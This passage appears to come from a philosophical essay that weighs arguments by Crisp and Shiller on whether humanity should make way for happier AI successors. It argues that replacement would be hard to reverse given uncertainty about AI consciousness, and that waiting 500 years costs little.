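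Crisp's comparison works only if everything else is equal. In any real decision about replacement, we would be unsure whether the AIs felt anything, and many living people would strongly object. We might also have misjudged what makes human lives good. The decision would be hard to reverse, since an AI civilisation that regretted it could at best rebuild humans from records.

If humans wait 500 years, they can still decide whether to make way for AIs, and they will probably know much more about whether AIs are conscious. Shiller could object that waiting would lose 500 years of happier lives. But if the future lasts a million years, that is 0.05 percent of it, a small loss compared with a mistake that could spoil the rest.
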